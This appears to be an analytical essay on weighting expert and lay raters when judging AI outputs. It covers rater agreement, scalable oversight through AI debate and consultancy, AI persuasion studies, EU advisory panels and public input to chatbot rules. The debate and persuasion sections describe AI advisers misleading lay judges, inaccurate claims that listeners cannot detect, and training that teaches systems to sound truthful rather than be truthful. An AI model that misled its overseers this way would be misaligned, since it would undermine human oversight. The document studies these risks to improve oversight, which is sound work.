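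Subtracting each rater's own average removes a constant difference in strictness and is usually worth trying. It wouldn't help here because C gave nearly every reply the same score, so C's adjusted scores would barely distinguish the replies.

Jafari and colleagues seem too pessimistic on this question in thinking that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. An organiser could ask raters whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, and separately whether it recommends professional help. Psychiatrists should easily agree on both answers, as should lay raters. The psychiatrists would still disagree about whether a chatbot ought to include the reminder every time, but somebody could set a single rule for that instead of leaving it to each reply's rater.

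### Written standards

Experts can agree fairly well when they apply a detailed written standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviews senior experts, turns their reasoning into rules and has other experts apply them. Two experts who hadn't written the rules applied them to AI answers about the news. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 when sorting the cited sources into six types, 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned.

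Forum AI has a commercial interest in this result, and telling a newspaper from a think tank is easier than judging a reply to someone in crisis. The company also revises its rules wherever experts keep disagreeing, which is sensible but raises agreement whether or not the new rule is better. For example, its standard counts a one-sided essay as neutral if the user asked for one. Two experts can apply this rule identically even if a reasonable reader would reject it. Goldfarb and colleagues also didn't give the rules to lay raters, who might have applied them just as consistently.

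Experts' own accounts of how they judge may not make good rules for reproducing their judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had each given AI-written business proposals for qualities such as originality and market size. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of her background improved the match for only one of the nine and worsened it for seven.

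The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or they may have rationalised their scores, since they described their criteria after scoring. But the model was a small one from 2024 and may have used the criteria poorly. Forum AI's procedure avoids part of the problem by testing whether other people can apply a rule before relying on it.

### What low agreement proves

When a question has a correct answer, this much disagreement limits how accurate the experts can be on average, but it doesn't show that their ratings are worthless or that lay raters would do just as well. Whenever two raters give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the items, their average accuracy can't be higher than 1 − d/2. Hwang and colleagues' experts disagreed on 45 per cent of pairs, so if each pair had a correct verdict, they were right at most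 77.5 per cent of the time on average. Their rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because raters can agree on a wrong answer.

Raters who disagree often can still be useful. If two raters are each right with probability p, their errors are independent and the two possible answers are equally common, their kappa is (2p − 1)². Here is an invented comparison of two groups who judge whether replies are accurate:

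| Raters | Each is right | Kappa between two | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with independent errors | 80% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Lay raters who all go by how confident the reply sounds | 40% | 0.90 | About 40% |

An organiser who chose the group with the higher kappa would choose the wrong one. Shekar and colleagues' lay participants may have been a little like the second group, since they accepted most of the answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, therefore treats agreement as a context-dependent sign of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

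Agreement statistics also fall when the replies hardly differ. The psychiatrists' reliability was only 0.19 for the severity of a reply's potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. The rating guide made 5 the best score, and psychiatrist C averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on these questions. If nearly every reply was safe, the raters had few real differences to agree about. Jafari and colleagues instead read C's scores as signs of danger, which contradicts their guide and would mean that C found almost every reply extremely harmful. An organiser who wants to test whether experts can recognise dangerous replies should include plenty of them in the sample.

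Low agreement among experts isn't evidence in favour of lay raters. Jafari and colleagues had no lay raters to compare with the psychiatrists. *What Users Cannot See* measured both groups, and agreement about endorsement was only 0.08 among individual lay raters, compared with 0.40 among trained raters.

### Matching raters to tasks

Specialists should get the most weight when a rating depends on facts that other people don't know, such as which symptoms in a baby signal an emergency. The organiser should check that the specialist's field matches the question. Hwang and colleagues suggest letting specialists write some of the questions. They also think raters from neighbouring fields may be a better standard for a system that serves general researchers, because specialists can expect things that ordinary users don't need.

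A precise question matters a great deal when raters judge visible features of a reply. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on whether a supporter gave practical advice (0.77) but much less on whether a message communicated understanding (0.29). Even on practical advice, crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.34, while the AI judge's was 0.74. In one dataset, crowdworkers fell short of the experts despite an hour of training. An organiser with a limited budget may do better to pay experts to check an AI judge than to hire many lay raters.

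The recipient of a message is better placed than experts or crowdworkers to judge how it made them feel. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the messages they received. Crowdworkers matched those ratings better than experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Crowdworkers and recipients may have agreed more only because both rated generously, not because crowdworkers understood how recipients felt. A kappa of 0.33 is also low, so the organiser should ask the recipients themselves. She will still need someone with training to check whether a reply that made a person feel better also encouraged a mistaken belief.

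## Lay judges of AI systems that know more than they do

A physician knows enough to notice when a chatbot's advice about a feverish baby leaves out something important. On other questions, such as whether a very long proof or a large computer program is correct, an AI system may understand more than anyone available to check it. Everyone on the panel is then a lay judge relative to the system. The organiser can either defer to the system or look for a procedure that lets lay judges decide well. AI researchers call the search for such procedures scalable oversight.

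Lay judges should defer to an AI system, as to a human expert, only if there is evidence that it is accurate and unbiased. The organiser can test accuracy only on questions with known answers, which are probably easier than those she needs help with. Bias is a concern because developers train many systems on human ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a system only to sound truthful.

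### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and criticise each other's claims, and the judge decides between them. The experimenters assign the answers, so a consultant argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Debate should help if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Debate puts the judge in much the same position as Goldman's novice facing two rival experts, except that the organiser can make the advisers answer each other and limit how much each writes.

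In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges answered questions about short stories that only the advisers could read. With human advisers, mostly student debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy. When GPT-4 played the advisers, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for debate between AI advisers. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no adviser. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

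The hidden text probably explains much of this success. The judges knew almost nothing at the start, and the advisers could show them quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without such checks, a debater could invent a different story. Results are mixed when the advisers have no hidden text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges in such cases did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

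### A test on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues' own study, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2026, had no hidden text either. Its five experiments with human judges involved 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

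Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The researchers kept the groups with true and false general beliefs roughly equal in size, removing people at random from the larger group where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the first statement was that a US ban in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights, and the second was that the US paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and answered again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

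| Procedure | Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 individuals | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 individuals | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 panels of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 panels of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected 19 of the 92 individuals and misled four. Consultancy corrected 16 of 80 and misled 18, yet it raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 for debate. People who hear only one side may therefore feel surer without being more accurate.

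The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it made them good judges. Their accuracy started below 50 per cent, perhaps because the researchers had made the false statements plausible, and the 57.6 per cent they reached is not clearly better than chance with only 92 participants. The 9-point gap between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy has a standard error of about 8 points. Judges who began with the false general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent but were still wrong more often than right. No specialist checked the statements, so a few answers that the researchers marked wrong may have been right.

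Answers given with high confidence after a debate were more often right. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, answers with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all answers. An organiser could accept confident verdicts and look for better evidence on the rest.

### Panels of three

Carro and colleagues formed the panels after the judging was done, by sorting 216 people who had each judged a debate alone into groups of three who had read the same one. In the weighted vote, each person's vote counted in proportion to the confidence they stated after the debate, so one judge with a confidence of 90 could outvote two at 40.

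Weighting votes by confidence made almost no difference. It produced the right answer in 47 of the 72 panels, compared with 45 for a simple majority, and debate produced a net gain of 14 panels under both rules. With so few panels, the true accuracy of the weighted vote could plausibly be from 54 to 76 per cent.

The panels' advantage over individuals is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts. In the three experiments the panel members came from, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 63 per cent of the time.

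Panel members' earlier beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. After debate, the majority was right in 83 per cent of panels where most members had started with the true general belief, compared with 42 per cent where most had started with the false one. By Condorcet's theorem, adding people with the false belief would probably make a panel less likely to be right.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy. In another of the experiments, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organiser would probably do better to collect individual votes without discussion.

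Discussion can also lead a correct minority to give in to the majority. Carro and colleagues found signs of this among AI judges, but didn't test it in people. They told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, then had them discuss the debates in panels of three or seven. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted it 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent.

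This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It reversed when the panels mixed AI models and gave each judge a different persona. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges abandoned the correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and adopted it 27.8 per cent of the time. This is some reason to avoid a panel of identical AI judges, but it is weak evidence about how people behave.

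Replacing lay people with cheaper AI judges may not work. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but did not significantly change the accuracy of most other leading models when they judged without an assigned belief. A small model, Gemma-3-4b, was right 68 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27 per cent when it came second.

### Contested claims

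*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which many people have strong views. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. Each judge took part in several sessions, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 448 different people in each group.

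The mainstream judges were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 5 points, which could be due to chance. The mainstream judges did worse in consultancy partly because, when they were right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, they changed their minds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for sceptics. They may have been readier to trust an adviser who cited research.

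Judges were also badly overconfident after consultancy. Their Brier score was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate. They would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25.

### When deference would do better

These experiments make deference useless by design, because a consultant who is right half the time is no better than a coin. Real AI systems are often much more accurate than that. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges ended up right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded in the same way to a more reliable adviser, the results would be roughly as follows:

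| Adviser is right | Organiser adopts its answer | Judge questions it, then decides | Judge hears a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 79% | 70% |

An organiser with good evidence that the system is right more than 70 per cent of the time on such questions should therefore adopt its answers. Debate is valuable when she lacks such evidence or suspects that the system would mislead her on the most important question.

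Deferring to the AI systems would also have worked well on Carro and colleagues' questions. Without reading any debate, GPT-5.2 was right about 85 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93 per cent, far above the human panels. But those questions were about published facts that were probably in the systems' training data, unlike the questions on which an organiser most needs help.

### Judges who have heard an AI system argue

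Lay judges would be little use if a skilled arguer could talk them into anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them attempts to change someone's view on a British policy question. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place.

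The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate, as the correlation between the share of its claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

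This is a strong warning about consultancy, which also gives the judge one persuader and no opponent. It is weaker evidence against debate, because an opponent can point out false claims and the organiser can give both sides the same number of words. Policy questions depend partly on values, so the experiments don't show whether people's judgements became less accurate. The effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that won't help a panel that votes as soon as the conversation ends.

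An organiser might want a human specialist to argue against an AI system in front of a lay panel. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the AI could win even when the specialist is right, unless the rules limit how much and how fast it writes.

### What a comparison with experts would add

In the experiments with hidden stories, anyone who had read the text was in effect an expert. Khan and colleagues put the accuracy of such readers at 89 per cent or more, so debate made judges who hadn't read it almost as accurate. But reading a short story takes much less time than learning virology. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues had specialists judge the same debates as lay people, so their results can't show how far debate closes the gap between the two groups.

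A better test would give the same questions and debates to equally large panels of specialists and lay people, and record everyone's answers before and after each debate. Suppose debate raised specialists' accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent and lay people's from 50 to 65 per cent. A lay vote would be worth nothing before the debate, but afterwards a specialist's vote would be worth only about 2.8 lay votes. Specialists might be better at spotting invented facts, or more reluctant to give up a mistaken belief that their profession shares. The answer key would have to come from later events or experiments, not from other specialists.

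Even if debate made each lay judge fairly accurate, a large lay panel might not match a few specialists, because judges who read the same debate can all make the same mistake. In 46 per cent of the wrong judgements in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had failed to use important evidence. Such a failure could mislead a whole panel. An organiser could reduce this risk by running several debates on the same question and giving each judge a different one.

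## Experts and the public on AI oversight panels

Regulators and AI companies already seek advice from both specialists and the public, but usually through separate bodies that answer different questions. Few have tried to combine the two groups' judgements on a single question, so an organiser who wants to do that has to work out most of the rules herself.

### Two advisory bodies in the European Union

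The European Commission appointed the members of the EU AI Act's two advisory bodies on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). One of these, the Scientific Panel, has 60 independent experts in subjects such as advanced AI, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society. They advise on general-purpose models, including how to test them and which ones to classify as posing systemic risks, and can alert the Commission's AI Office to such risks.

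Panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and they must declare their interests publicly, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports. An outside auditor paid by a developer would fail this test, as would an evaluator working inside the company under contract. Either might still see evidence that the panel can't, so requiring independence can limit access to evidence.

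The other body, the Advisory Forum, advises on the Act as a whole. It has 174 selected members from universities, civil society and industry, plus five permanent members such as the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. The forum represents a wider range of interests than the panel, but it isn't a lay body. Its members applied for their seats, and the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* describes them as providing technical expertise. Neither body includes a random sample of citizens.

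The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigns for civil society and has a staff member on the forum, counted 36 members from non-profits. If the 174 selected members voted by simple majority, those 36 would need 52 allies to win. But ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that the forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs in July 2026. The Commission took nine months to choose members after applications closed, so in early 2026 the forum had no say on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. It is too soon to judge what difference either body makes.

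### Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

Anthropic trains its chatbots partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible replies. In an early public exercise in 2023, 1,002 American adults helped Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to write an alternative constitution (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends.

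Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score for consensus:

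GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with statement s. Suppose group A contains 80 per cent of the participants:

| Statement | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

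The first statement would win a simple vote, but only the second would pass the cut-off of 0.723. Like the rule for publishing Community Notes, this scoring method favours agreement between people who usually disagree, and gives specialists no extra weight. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If there were three groups and 86 per cent of each agreed, the second statement would score 0.64 and fail.

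The researchers made several choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off to give the public's constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also removed proposals they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people.

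Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. Raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. On opinion polls, the public's model matched the answers of Americans of every political leaning 2 to 3 percentage points less closely, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want a chatbot to follow their rules may not also want it to share their views.

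OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a different method, comparing people's judgements with the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

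The 80 per cent agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If it refers to choices between two replies, guessing would produce 50 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the AI model had learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

A researcher and an automated system each looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a proposal to allow erotica for adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

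A later data release shows that participants also rated six criteria for each request from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Nobody else saw the criteria a participant added, OpenAI explains, so the ratings don't show how many people would have supported them. In Anthropic's exercise, participants could vote on one another's ideas. But in both exercises, the developer or its research partners chose the method, and participants couldn't make the company adopt anything.

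### Background and experience

Even when a sample represents the population, its overall result can hide disagreement between groups. In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset in which many people with different backgrounds rated the same chatbot conversations for safety. It keeps each group's ratings separate because the researchers regard safety as partly a matter of culture and social position. If 20 per cent of 80 raters from one group and 60 per cent of 20 raters from another call a reply unsafe, the overall figure is only 28 per cent. A majority vote would then pass a reply that most of the smaller group considers unsafe.

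As with the consumers in *A Toolbox*, the smaller group may have stricter standards, or it may know something the larger group doesn't. Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish these explanations, as a study of AI-generated images shows.

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants discussed pictures of objects from their own lives, such as a guide cane or a festival boat, and explained what made a picture acceptable. The researchers turned their comments into checklists. The participants had no training in AI, but someone who has used a cane for years has expertise on canes from experience.

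That experience exposed errors made by an AI system. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own checklist for a braille notetaker, the checklist required a screen, which is no use to a blind person. GPT-4o also required a guide cane to have a red band, which participants said often signals that the user is deafblind. Other points were preferences. Notetakers can have either a standard or a braille keyboard, and blind participants preferred pictures with a braille one, though the final checklist allowed both.

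The researchers then tested whether someone else could apply the checklists. For each object, the person who had run the workshops and a colleague who hadn't met the participants each marked 50 new images. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

| Object | Images that passed | Colleague's verdict matched | GPT-4o's verdict matched | Rejecting every image would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
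| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Few images passed, so someone who rejected everything would have done almost as well as the colleague, even though the agreement looks high for most objects. The guide cane was the best test because it had the most acceptable images, and the colleague did barely better on it than someone who rejected everything.

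Many of the disagreements came from knowledge that the checklist left out. One criterion said a saree must not have "heavy embellishments". The workshop leader remembered participants accepting a decorated border, while the colleague thought the rule forbade all decoration. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving raters example images and guidance on borderline cases. An organiser could also ask the people whose experience produced a checklist to mark a sample, which would test the workshop leader's interpretation too.

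The study has limits. The researchers dropped criteria on which participants disagreed, so the checklists may favour the majority view within each community. Participants also disagreed on a third of the workshop images, and 27 people are too few to represent three communities.

### A mixed panel with known weights

Suppose a chatbot explains how to find a tracking device hidden in a car. This would help people who are being stalked, but a stalker might also learn from it where to hide a device. An organiser asks three specialists in stalking technology and twelve lay raters whether the answer would give a stalker real help. All fifteen first took a test of 50 seed questions about similar answers, scored against documented cases and trials with real devices. On average, the specialists got 85 per cent right and the lay raters 60 per cent.

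If their votes are independent, these figures give each specialist a log-odds weight of 1.73 and each lay rater 0.41. Three specialists who agree therefore narrowly outweigh twelve lay raters who all disagree with them, by 5.20 to 4.87, but the probability that the specialists are right is only 58 per cent. If the specialists split two to one, the lay raters can overrule the specialist majority by voting at least nine to three against it.

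| Rule | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| Majority of the twelve lay raters, with a coin toss for ties | 75% |
| Equal vote of all fifteen | 89% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 93.9% |
| Log-odds weights for all fifteen | 94.7% |

An equal vote does worse than asking the specialists alone, and ideal weights do better than the specialists by less than one percentage point. Lay raters therefore add little on this factual question, even if the organiser knows everyone's accuracy and all errors are independent.

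Their errors probably aren't independent. The lay raters might all assume that an answer can't help a stalker if it is written for victims. The specialists might all have learned from cases involving older devices. The formula for effective votes, though only a rough guide for yes-or-no questions, shows how much this could matter:

| Correlation among lay errors | Correlation among specialist errors | Weight of twelve agreeing lay raters | Weight of three agreeing specialists | Who prevails |
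|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.87 | 5.20 | Specialists, narrowly |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.32 | 5.20 | Specialists, easily |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.87 | 2.60 | Lay raters |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 2.60 | Specialists, narrowly |

The organiser could estimate these correlations from the seed questions by checking how often people in each group get the same ones wrong. But three specialists who each get seven or eight of 50 questions wrong won't have many shared errors to count.

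The test also leaves the lay raters' accuracy uncertain. A rater who gets 30 of the 50 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy of about 46 to 74 per cent, which corresponds to a weight between −0.16 and 1.05. If all twelve were equally accurate, luck alone would typically produce a highest score of about 71 per cent and a lowest of about 49. The organiser would then give the luckiest rater more than twice the weight he deserved and the unluckiest a slightly negative weight.

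The organiser can reduce this problem by giving every lay rater the group's average weight. Twelve people's answers narrow the plausible range for their average accuracy to about 56 to 64 per cent, or a somewhat wider range if they find the same questions hard. This is still too imprecise to settle a close case, because twelve agreeing lay raters would outweigh the three specialists if the lay raters' true accuracy were 61 per cent instead of 60. When the totals are this close, the organiser should treat the result as a tie and look for more evidence, perhaps by asking somebody to follow the chatbot's instructions with a real device.

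### Whether the risk is acceptable

Suppose the panel estimates that the answer would help three stalkers for every thousand victims it helps. The organiser asks whether that ratio is acceptable. Two of the three specialists and five of the twelve lay raters say yes.

If she applies the same weights, "acceptable" wins by 5.50 to 4.57, but if she counts everyone equally, it loses by eight votes to seven. The log-odds weights have no justification here, because the seed questions measured only how well people could tell whether an answer would help a stalker. No answer key could measure who was right about how much harm to tolerate. As Estlund argues, knowing more than others doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for them. Equal weighting doesn't make the answer correct either, though it may be a fairer way to decide.

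The organiser can instead report the two groups separately, as two of three and five of twelve, with their reasons. It would also help to ask each person for the highest number of stalkers per thousand victims they would accept. If the factual estimate later rises from three to ten, she can then work out, without calling the panel back, how many people would still approve. She should also hear from people who have been stalked, and report their answers separately, because they stand to gain or lose the most.

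The reasons may show that some of the disagreement is factual. A lay rater might reject the answer because he believes no victim would need it. The organiser can take that claim back to the specialists, share their reply with the rater and ask him again. If he still rejects the answer because he thinks a chatbot should never risk helping a stalker, more evidence won't resolve the disagreement.

Twelve lay raters are also weak evidence of public opinion. Even if they were a random sample, five approvals out of twelve would be compatible with public support of anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 would narrow that to about 3 percentage points either way. It would therefore make sense to ask a large sample about a general limit on risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI asked large samples about their rules, and have a small panel judge which AI answers exceed it. Someone with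 authority must still set the limit and explain why, especially if most people wanted a different one.

### Objections to separating fact from value

Critics of this approach argue that experts' values affect the factual question before anyone votes on it. Someone has to choose the seed questions, define "real help", and decide whether to count fear and lost sleep as well as physical attacks. A specialist might count only information that a stalker couldn't easily find elsewhere as real help, while a victim might also count anything that saves the stalker time. The public exercises had the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it chose influenced the feedback it received, and the moderators in Anthropic's exercise decided which ideas the public could vote on.

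The objection is right that a factual question always depends on someone's choice of what to measure, but making that choice public doesn't make everyone's opinion on the facts equally good. An organiser can let lay members and people with experience of stalking help define the harm before the specialists estimate it. If two definitions have support, the specialists can estimate the harm under both. If the estimates are similar, the choice of definition doesn't affect the decision. If they differ, the panel can see how much the definition matters.

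A yes-or-no answer also hides how cautious each specialist is. One may answer "yes, it would help a stalker" when she thinks the chance is 20 per cent, while another may say yes only when he thinks it is 60 per cent. If the specialists give probabilities instead, the whole panel can set the threshold.

Whoever briefs a lay panel can also influence its answers. A briefing that begins with a woman murdered by someone who had tracked her car will probably produce different answers from one that begins with a woman who found a tracker in time. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that lay people would struggle to notice inaccuracies in a persuasive briefing.

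Giving people no briefing also affects what they propose. In trial runs of Anthropic's exercise without example statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules for things outside its scope. Huang and colleagues therefore supplied 21 examples, and argue that these probably made little difference because participants soon had many other statements to vote on. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving some participants different examples.

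An organiser could test whether a briefing's wording influences people's answers. She could ask a victims' charity and an advocate of open information to write one briefing each, have both sides check the facts, and randomly assign one version to each half of a large sample. With 500 people in each half, a difference of 10 percentage points in the share who accept the risk would be about three times its standard error, which would be strong evidence that the wording had influenced the answers. She should publish both figures, and perhaps let everyone read the other briefing and answer again. With twelve people the test would show almost nothing, which is another reason to ask a larger sample about values than about facts.
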